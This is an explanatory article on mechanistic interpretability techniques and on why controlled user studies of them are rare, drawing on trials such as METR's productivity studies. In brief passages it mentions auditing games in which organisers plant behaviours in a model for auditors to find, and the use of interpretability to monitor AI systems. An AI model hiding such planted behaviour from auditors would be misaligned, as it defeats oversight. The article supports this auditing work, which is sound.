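# Why mechanistic interpretability has so few controlled user studies

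## What mechanistic interpretability and controlled user studies are

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal components and computations. Engineers design the process that trains a modern AI system but not the mechanisms it produces, and they mostly cannot explain how those mechanisms work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review that collects the views of researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. It lists the field's goals: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internals, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

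Several of those hopes concern oversight, which means people checking what an AI system does and correcting it. A controlled user study is an experiment designed to answer questions such as whether someone with these tools checks a system better than a similar person without them.

### The main techniques

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each of the model's layers then revises in turn. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

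The running example uses two prompts from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that brings these techniques to non-experts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". An interpretability researcher wants to know where in the model's computation the city comes from.

The **logit lens** is the simplest way to look at a model's activations. Normally the step that turns activations into word scores runs only once, at the end. The logit lens applies it after every layer, turning each intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, and found that early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses while later layers closed in on the final answer. In the Eiffel Tower prompt,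 the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 of a 70-billion-parameter model. Nostalgebraist warned in the post that the lens shows only part of what is going on. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high in layer 10, and information the answer depends on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses the information found with the lens. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and gets "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. When Lincroft and colleagues replaced the layer-20 activation at the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the one from "Tower", the answer changed to "Paris", so that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.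 If the answer had stayed "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else. A single patch supports a claim about only one place in one pair of prompts, so researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and prompts before drawing broader conclusions.

A **feature** is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with a concept a person can name. Features rarely line up with single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis is that networks hold more concepts than an activation has numbers, and get away with it because only a few concepts are in play at a time. A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is an auxiliary network that tries to unpack them. From an activation *x* it computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each of a very large number of features, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up each feature's own direction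 *d*ᵢ in proportion to its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant offset. In a common version, training minimises ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of feature strengths penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. A successful SAE might have an Eiffel Tower feature that is strong at the word "Tower" and close to zero throughout the Colosseum prompt.

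The features this process produces have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for what they seem to have in common. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), by the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known example, a combination of neurons in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

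**Activation steering** means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at some layer. Adding enough of an Eiffel Tower direction during the Colosseum prompt should pull the answer toward Paris, though adding too much tends to produce gibberish. Anthropic turned up its bridge feature and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. The model kept bringing up the bridge.

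A **circuit** is a group of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. A circuit for landmark questions might contain parts that assemble "Colosseum" from its fragments, parts that retrieve the city, and parts that carry the city to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to answer. A proposed circuit starts as a hypothesis, which researchers test by patching, sometimes one connection at a time.

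### The parts of a controlled user study

Lincroft and colleagues also ran an experiment on their tool, and its design shows what the parts are and why each is there.

The team recruited 61 participants online and screened out anyone with a formal background in AI. None of the participants had built PatchLens. Someone who built a tool knows which prompts work well, where to look on the screen, and whether an odd output is meaningful or a malfunction, so a builder's success is weak evidence that others would succeed. The builders can still run the study, as they did here, as long as the participants are new to the tool.

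Participants were randomly assigned to a tool. If they had chosen for themselves, the keen ones might all have picked the more exciting option, and the experiment would have ended up measuring keenness. Random assignment removes this bias, but small groups can still differ by chance. Here, the people who did not get PatchLens started out more interested in learning about AI.

The comparison condition is what participants without the tool get instead, and it determines how a result can be interpreted. People might do better after an hour with almost any decent teaching material than after an hour with nothing. Lincroft and colleagues therefore gave the other group Transformer Explainer, an established interactive diagram of how a language model is put together, so that both groups had interactive material and the difference was in its content. Another option is a placebo explanation, which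 is random or shuffled but looks like a real one. If people do just as well with the placebo, the information in the explanation was not what helped them. Something else did, such as reading more slowly or feeling encouraged.

Everyone then answered the same thirteen multiple-choice questions, which the team scored against a fixed key. The questions are the task with a known right answer, and the number of correct answers is the measured outcome. Without a key, the team would have had only the participants' own impression that the tool was enlightening. Writing a fair test also takes care. On review, the team found that all the answer options to one question mentioned the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer taught and the PatchLens tutorial did not, so they reported the comparison both with and without that question. Uplift is any gain in performance that access to a tool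 causes. In this report, the tool's user can be a person or an AI agent.

This was a between-subjects design, in which each person experiences only one condition. The team chose it because knowledge gained from one tool would have carried over to the other. In a within-subject design, each person works under both conditions, usually in varying order, and is compared with themselves. People differ a great deal in ability, and removing those differences lets a study use fewer participants. The drawback is carry-over, because participants can't unlearn what the first tool taught them or forget a fault they have already found.

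A null result is a study that finds no statistically reliable difference. It may mean that the tool makes no difference, or that the study was too small or its test too crude to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A null result counts more heavily against a tool if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The PatchLens experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.2 questions out of thirteen, so it would probably have missed a true gain of one question. Its knowledge comparison was inconclusive, and Lincroft and colleagues rightly claim neither that one tool taught more nor that the two are equivalent.

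### Three kinds of evaluation

Most evaluations of interpretability tools are not controlled user studies. Researchers usually classify evaluations using the scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Later papers sometimes swap its terms, so it helps to know the original definitions.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with real people doing real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients. A shortened or partial version of the task still counts if the people are experts in the domain. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by other humans help people do the same task.

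*Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Participants can be laypeople, which makes studies cheaper and allows larger samples. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation).

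*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of method, but they also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Four measures that come up often in work on language models fit into this scheme, with some friction.

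A reconstruction-error score measures how much an SAE loses when it rebuilds a model's activations. A severe version of this test puts the rebuilt activations into the running model and measures how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Such scores are functionally grounded, since they measure how much of the model's activity the features capture without testing whether anyone can understand them.

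An evaluation of feature labels is human-grounded when people judge how well each label fits its feature. If a language model does the judging, as is now common, the evaluation is functionally grounded because no people take part.

A quiz in which people predict what a model will do is human-grounded and clearly a case of forward simulation. The PatchLens quiz is harder to classify, because its category depends on the claim it is used to support as much as on the procedure. PatchLens is a teaching tool, and the quiz questions are about how language models work in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of application-grounded evaluation include a system of homework hints that researchers judge by students' test scores. By that standard, the quiz is an application-grounded test of PatchLens as a teaching tool. As evidence about oversight, it is at best a proxy task, a measurable substitute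 for the task one cares about.

A study that counts the real faults auditors find in a model while using a tool is application-grounded, because finding such faults is the auditors' actual job. But if every auditor has the tool, the study has no comparison condition and so isn't controlled. A study can also be controlled without using a realistic task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude from their scheme that a paper's claim should match its type of evaluation. A better reconstruction score supports the claim that an SAE reconstructs better, but not the claim that it helps people oversee AI.

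### True, understood and useful

The rule is easy to break because people often make three different claims together: that an explanation is true of the model, that a person understands it, and that the person acts better because of it.

It is already hard to establish whether an interpretation of a model is true. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they describe convincing interpretations that later proved false. In one case, people labelled directions in the activity of the language model BERT by looking at the text that activated each direction most. Their labels for the same direction differed dramatically depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Each label looked sensible on its own, so a reader could have understood it and still been misled about the model.

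An explanation can also be true without helping its audience understand. A complete list of a network's parameters describes exactly what the network computes, but nobody can understand the computation by reading it. In a less extreme case, before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students the standard logit lens display, a coloured grid of layers against token positions. The grid was accurate, but the students struggled to connect it to the model's running state.

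The step people most readily take for granted is the one from understanding to better action. The review's definition helps to hide this step, because Sharkey and colleagues count someone as understanding a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour or to achieve some other practical goal. A person can do one of these without being able to do the other. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants saw predictions from models that behaved identically and differed only in presentation. Some models used few input variables and others many, and some showed their workings while others were black boxes. These predictive models were far simpler than a modern language model, so there was no doubt that the displayed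 workings were the real ones.

People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, so they understood it in the sense that forward simulation measures. But they were no better at following the model's advice when doing so would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing the model's sizeable mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information. If the experiment had tested only prediction, the transparent model would have looked like a success.

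## Case studies in which the researcher is the user

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team measured what people did with an explanation. Papers in mechanistic interpretability more often present case studies in which the researchers are the users. People who built a tool, or know it well, demonstrate it on an example they chose. An expert picks a behaviour or component, inspects the model's internals, forms a hypothesis, intervenes to test it, and writes up the case. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. If a check fails, they revise the division or the description.

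Researchers were acting as their own users before mechanistic interpretability had its name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues trace the practice to the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected individual neurons by hand and reported what they saw. In text models, for example, they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A team at OpenAI then made this kind of inspection into a research programme with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on a network that classifies images. Researchers have since moved on to language models and much larger tools, but the essay's main example is small enough to follow in full.

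### A case study step by step

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Some neurons in its early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while some in its later layers respond to objects such as dog heads. Olah and colleagues picked a family of neurons in an early layer that seemed to respond to curved lines. Curves interested them because they lie between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as faces.

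The hypothesis was that each neuron in the family detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. The neurons might instead have been responding to lines in general, or to something that often appears with curves in photographs.

The team began by having a computer adjust an image until it excited a neuron as strongly as possible, and the resulting images reliably showed curves. This is causal evidence, because the procedure added everything in those images to make the neuron fire. They then looked at the photographs that excited each neuron most and found curves at the expected angle. Photographs that excited it moderately tended to show imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. In tests with artificial drawings, the neurons responded to curves near their preferred orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers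 gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped firing as the next in the family started, and together the family covered every orientation.

The next step was to examine the connections between neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number set by training that determines how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. Much of the input to the curve detectors comes from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. A five-by-five grid of weights links each crude detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the full detector activates when the crude detectors find short pieces of curve in the right places and with the right orientations. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the following layer, neurons for circles, spirals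 and other curved shapes use the curve detectors' output as one would expect.

Finally, the researchers wrote weights by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. A serious misunderstanding of the mechanism would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights and could not rule out that some rare image makes a curve detector fire for another reason. They could not interpret other neurons as detectors of one thing. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no common theme.

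### The natural-science defence

The essay also explains why its authors thought this was the right kind of evidence. They draw on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described how fields struggle before their members agree on what to study and how to judge results. Interpretability seemed to them to be at this stage. They saw two common proposals for judging its results, benchmarks, which researchers from deep learning wanted, and user studies, which researchers from human-computer interaction wanted.

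Olah and colleagues proposed borrowing standards from natural science. They saw a neural network as "an object of empirical investigation", rather like an organism, and thought researchers should make falsifiable claims about it. They complained that existing standards often tested "whether an interpretability method is useful rather than whether we're learning true statements". Claims about circuits meet their standard because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. However, such claims cover only a tiny part of the network. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits.

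So the people who shaped this style knew about user studies and preferred another standard. They argued partly from the history of the microscope, which by their account languished as a scientific instrument for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Their reply to colleagues who worried that interpretability was too qualitative to be taken seriously was that the discovery of cells was also qualitative and still changed the world.

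The comparison caught on. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the computer scientist Hullman recalls hearing Olah make it in a talk seven or eight years earlier. She says the curiosity-led work that followed produced new ways of seeing what goes on inside models, but adds that no researcher wants to look back on years spent making up problems and solutions mainly for other researchers.

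The microscope is a good counterexample to the view that a discovery needs a benchmark score. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability will be useful, because people remember the microscope for having succeeded and have forgotten most of the instruments that led nowhere. *Zoom In* also recounts that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and that the third, that they form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper uses this story to defend bold claims, which seems fair for a young science, but someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to release can't be as tolerant of one claim in three being wrong.

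### From one discovery to a useful tool

A reader might finish a good case study believing that the tool will help people oversee AI systems. *Zoom In* does not make that claim, and getting there takes four premises:

1. The expert found something true about the model.
2. The expert needed the tool to find it.
3. Other people could find such things with the tool.
4. They would find them when it matters.

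Case studies are best at showing whether an explanation of a model is true. Interventions can confirm a mechanism without participants, as the handmade curve detectors did. A single solid case also proves that a kind of discovery is possible, even if nobody knows how often the method works. In 2020 many researchers doubted that individual neurons had meanings at all, so one well-tested family of neurons was a substantial result.

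Whether a discovery **needed** interpretability is harder to establish, and it depends on what the discovery is about. No one could learn that InceptionV1 contains a curve detector without looking inside, so claims about internals meet this condition almost trivially. Overseers, however, mostly care about what a system does. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers understood only in retrospect that it used a Fourier transform, a mathematical technique based on waves. The network's correct answers would not have revealed that method, but someone who only wanted to know whether the answers were correct could have checked them without looking inside.

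In another example, closer to oversight, some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. An overseer would want to know this because such a model may do badly on a fish that nobody is holding. Researchers might discover the problem by inspecting the model's internals, or by cropping the hands out of some photographs and checking whether the answers change. The crop is easy once someone has thought of it, so the value of the interpretability tool depends on whether, and how soon, researchers would have thought of it anyway. A case study can't measure this because it has no comparison condition.

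A case study in which the researcher is the user usually doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose one team tries its tool on a single behaviour and explains it, while another tries twenty behaviours, explains one and publishes only that one. The two papers could look identical, although the second team's success rate was 5%. Olah and colleagues do describe neurons they couldn't explain, and their general impression after "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" was that most are understandable. That impression is useful evidence, but it is not a count of successes and failures on randomly chosen neurons.

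The hours the team spent also matter to whether other people could make the same finding. The team saw curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and took this as what they called anecdotal evidence that the same features form in different models. Even conclusive evidence that the finding holds across networks would not show whether another person could have made it. A newcomer might look at a few images that excite the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, see only cats, and call it a cat detector. Experts know to keep looking, but a write-up of their success won't show how much of it came from the tool and how much from that habit.

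Another question is whether interpretability methods can find problems when it matters. A researcher doing a case study can choose a promising component and study it for as long as they like, whereas an overseer may have a new model, a deadline and no idea whether anything is wrong with it. Auditing games, in which auditors look for a behaviour that the organisers planted in a model, test more directly whether an overseer could find a problem. For now, Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

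Case studies are worth publishing as early demonstrations, even if only the researcher has used the tool. Engineers often start with a prototype that only its inventor can operate, and they aren't expected to run a randomised trial first. But a case study of this kind doesn't show that the tool would help anyone else.

### What users' own reports are worth

Case studies often contain some evidence about whether the tool was needed, because the researchers say that it led them to the discovery. Their account should get some weight, since they remember how they made the discovery. But if they say they wouldn't have made it without the tool, they are guessing, because they never searched without it.

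METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested how well skilled people make such guesses about a different kind of tool, the AI coding assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the large software projects they would be working on. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, 246 in all, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in completion time:

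S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. The team estimated S with a regression that adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be.

The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated a 20% reduction. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

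The result is based on working times that the programmers logged themselves. They also predicted the length of individual tasks fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the times they later recorded. But they misjudged the effect of the tool, which is easy to do because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Randomisation makes up for this by comparing many tasks done with AI and many done without it. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

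Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant had less to add, and they used the AI tools of early 2025.

The slowdown has probably not lasted. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

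METR (2026) calls these data an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. A study of a popular interpretability tool could have the same problem if the tool's regular users refused to join the control group.

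One way around this is to give every participant a tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same model-training code run faster, using one of two AI models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

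The follow-up also leaves the gap between AI's believed and measured effects on productivity unchanged. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) noted that it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure of productivity. The median respondent to the survey claimed that AI made them three times as fast. For the value of their work, which METR considers more meaningful than speed, median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

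Some self-reports are much higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew partly on informal polls of the company's staff. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

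None of this is evidence that interpretability researchers overrate their tools. The coding trial measured time, while a case study reports a discovery, which other researchers can test by editing the model. The analogy applies only to the claim that the tool was responsible for the discovery, and even there it is imperfect. People who build an interpretability tool know it far better than most of the programmers knew their code editor, which only 44% had used before, and this might make them better judges of whether it helped. On the other hand, although none of the programmers had spent years developing the editor, those who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the rest.

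The more often users would say a useless tool helped them, the weaker a favourable report is as evidence that a tool helps. Suppose 90% of users say a helpful tool helped them and 70% say the same of a useless one. A reader who initially thought the tool equally likely to be helpful or useless should, after one favourable report, put the chance that it is helpful at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. The METR trial suggests that the percentage for useless tools could be high.

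Testimony can be more useful when it is more specific. The programmers told Becker and colleagues that AI did worse in large, complex projects and missed things they knew from experience. The researchers used these comments to work out what had probably slowed the programmers down. Interpretability researchers could provide similar material by recording what they suspected before they opened the tool, how long they searched, and which attempts failed.

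## How rare controlled studies are, and why

Few researchers run controlled studies, which supply the comparison that case studies lack. It is hard to say exactly how few, because the published counts cover explainable AI, the wider field of methods for making AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. Each count also depends heavily on its search criteria.

### What the counts include

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had titles or abstracts suggesting that people had helped to evaluate something. They reviewed those 253 and found some kind of study with humans in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

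The real share is almost certainly higher. The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Its terms did not include "study" or "participant", so it could easily have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 participants". The team did not check the other 18,001 papers for human studies, so 0.7% is a rough lower bound. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test with people.

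Other reviews suggest they missed a lot. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) used search terms that included "user study" and "participant", and found 97 relevant papers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers only saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output, but it found 68 user studies in 52 publications.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found a much higher share by counting only papers that introduced a new explanation method. Of 312 such papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, 22% included a user study. That is about 69 papers, more than half of Suh's total. Only 23% of those user studies involved experts in the relevant domain, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers.

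A more recent count falls in between. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A 12% error rate is high for measuring something that occurs in 11% of papers, although the share claiming a user study stayed between 9% and 11% at all six conference meetings covered.

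| Count | Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with matching terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 introducing a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | about 11% |

Not every human study is controlled. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues found did little more than ask participants whether an explanation was explainable, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. The share of papers that compare people with and without a tool on a measured task must therefore be smaller than any figure in the table.

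Nobody seems to have published a count for mechanistic interpretability alone. Suh's search would have missed much of the field because it required a word like "interpretable" right beside "AI" or "machine learning", and an abstract about the mechanistic interpretability of language models need not contain such a phrase. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 19% of the papers they examined, or roughly 120, as primarily about mechanistic interpretability, and recorded which papers claimed a user study. They did not publish the overlap, but it should be easy to calculate from their data.

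Any such count would also depend on what the field includes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, in which researchers train a small model to read information out of a larger model's activations. Probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method.

### An informal count for steering

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two works on activation steering that had measured outcomes for users. One tested a tool called ConceptViz with 12 people, mainly for usability. In the other, Diallo and colleagues had 190 people rate the emotion in text from a steered model. Neither measured whether steering helped people do a task better.

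Labarta's team also interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers, who used steering to debug an image model. All eight worked first without steering and then with it. The team acknowledges that participants may have reasoned differently in the second phase simply because they were more familiar with the task.

The count of two is based on what one team knew, and the team doesn't describe a systematic search, so it may well have missed earlier experiments. Such work is hard to find because one technique can have several names. Labarta and colleagues note that activation patching is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". PatchLens came out later and could count as a third case, but only under a generous definition, since its users swap activations between prompts instead of turning a feature up or down. Even if the true number were several times larger,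 it would still be small for a technique that researchers often present as a way for people to control models.

### Why researchers rarely run them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, names publication incentives as one cause of the field's lack of practical impact. Conferences can accept a paper because its method is new, without evidence that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no agreed test of success. Although the paper doesn't set out to explain the lack of user studies, its argument applies there too, because a team that spends months recruiting participants could have spent them developing another method.

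The counts fit this explanation. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed a new method. Nauta and colleagues found that from 2016 to 2020 the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share relying only on anecdotes fell, while the share with user studies stayed at about 20%. Authors were apparently willing to evaluate their methods more rigorously, as long as the evaluation could be automated. But the same pattern could arise because user studies are slow and expensive, which Moshkovitz's team suggests, on anecdotal evidence, is why machine learning researchers avoid them.

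Mechanistic interpretability has little contact with research on human-computer interaction, which probably makes controlled user studies rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, and that field's researchers know how to recruit participants and design tasks. Early in the development of mechanistic interpretability, Olah and colleagues considered user studies but preferred the standards of natural science. Even in the more closely related field of language-system interpretability, many researchers initially criticised the newcomers for rediscovering existing methods, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*. Lincroft and colleagues report that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output still comes from outside the mechanistic branch.

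There are signs of more contact with users. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people who use mechanistic interpretability in their research to 15- to 30-minute interviews about their experiences and difficulties. Three of the four investigators also wrote PatchLens. The team does not appear to have published results yet. Interviews can't measure uplift, but they could help a later experimenter choose a task that users care about.

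The tools are also hard to use. Orgad and colleagues write that users need a deep understanding of model internals and experience with specialised software, and that outsiders rarely use them when something simpler is available. Anyone who wants to run an experiment with outsiders must therefore build a usable tool first.

The history of PatchLens shows the work involved. The philosophy students at the first workshop had to read and combine pieces of Python code even to answer simple questions. Lincroft and colleagues then built a graphical version and tried it on ten more students. Nine of them filled in a standard usability questionnaire, and their average score was 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. After further changes, the version in the 61-person experiment scored 59.1 with different users. Even then, 35% of the people using it mentioned trouble with the interface,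 compared with 10% in the experiment's other group. If a tool like this produces a null result, the reason may be that people couldn't work the controls, even if the information it offers is valuable.

The lack of ground truth is a more fundamental problem, because experimenters need to know the right answer to score participants, and nobody knows the right answers about the inside of a large network. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about using explanation methods, and 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Inspecting the explanation isn't enough, because, as Nauta and colleagues point out, one that looks unreasonable may be wrong or may accurately describe a model that reasons badly.

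Missing ground truth makes it hard to grade explanations, but it is a weak reason not to test people, because a user study can score what participants do with an explanation instead. Barez and colleagues recommend forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output and are scored against the actual output, with a comparison group that sees no explanation. They also suggest asking people to find the cause of an error with and without help. Experimenters can plant the error themselves so that they know its cause.

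Closed weights explain even less of the shortage of controlled studies. Most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private for their most capable systems. Orgad and colleagues see an awkward tension in this, because those systems are a large part of the reason for doing safety research. Outsiders therefore can't test tools on such models, but they can still use open ones. PatchLens, for example, runs on shared research servers that offer models with up to 405 billion parameters. Companies have access to their own models and employ people who could take part in a study.

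The last common explanation is that the tools change within months, so a study may be out of date when it appears. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, for example, had probably stopped being true by the time of its follow-up. Some researchers cite rapid change as one reason interpretability is too immature to test. But change alone didn't stop METR from running its trial, and techniques tend to outlast the software that implements them. The logit lens dates from 2020, and PatchLens uses it in its original form. Lincroft and colleagues passed over newer variants partly because they would have to be fitted separately to each model.

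### How many people a study needs

Finding enough qualified participants is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that auditors without a tool find a planted fault 40% of the time, and that the tool would raise this to 60%. By convention, experimenters want 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false positive if the tool actually makes no difference. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is:

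n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The square roots describe how much the results would vary by chance. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04, or 96.8, so the study needs 97 people per group, or 194 in total.

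The required number falls steeply as the expected effect grows, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two success rates. A study would need nearly 390 people per group if the tool raised success from 40% to 50%, but only 23 if it raised success from 40% to 80%.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people are trained to use these tools, but experience with them appears to be rare. Only one of the eight specialists whom Labarta and colleagues recruited had used activation steering before. Of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about four had used mechanistic interpretability in the project they described. But the same team counted roughly 120 papers on the subject, which probably have several hundred authors between them. So the 194 qualified people needed for a single study very likely exist, but they would be a large fraction of everyone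 qualified.

Such a study would also take a lot of the specialists' time. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), human judges assessed interpretability research by rerunning its code and testing whether its findings generalised, a task at least comparable to a serious audit. Each evaluation took them 2.2 hours on average. If 194 specialists each did one task of that length, the total would be about 427 hours, not counting training or failed sessions.

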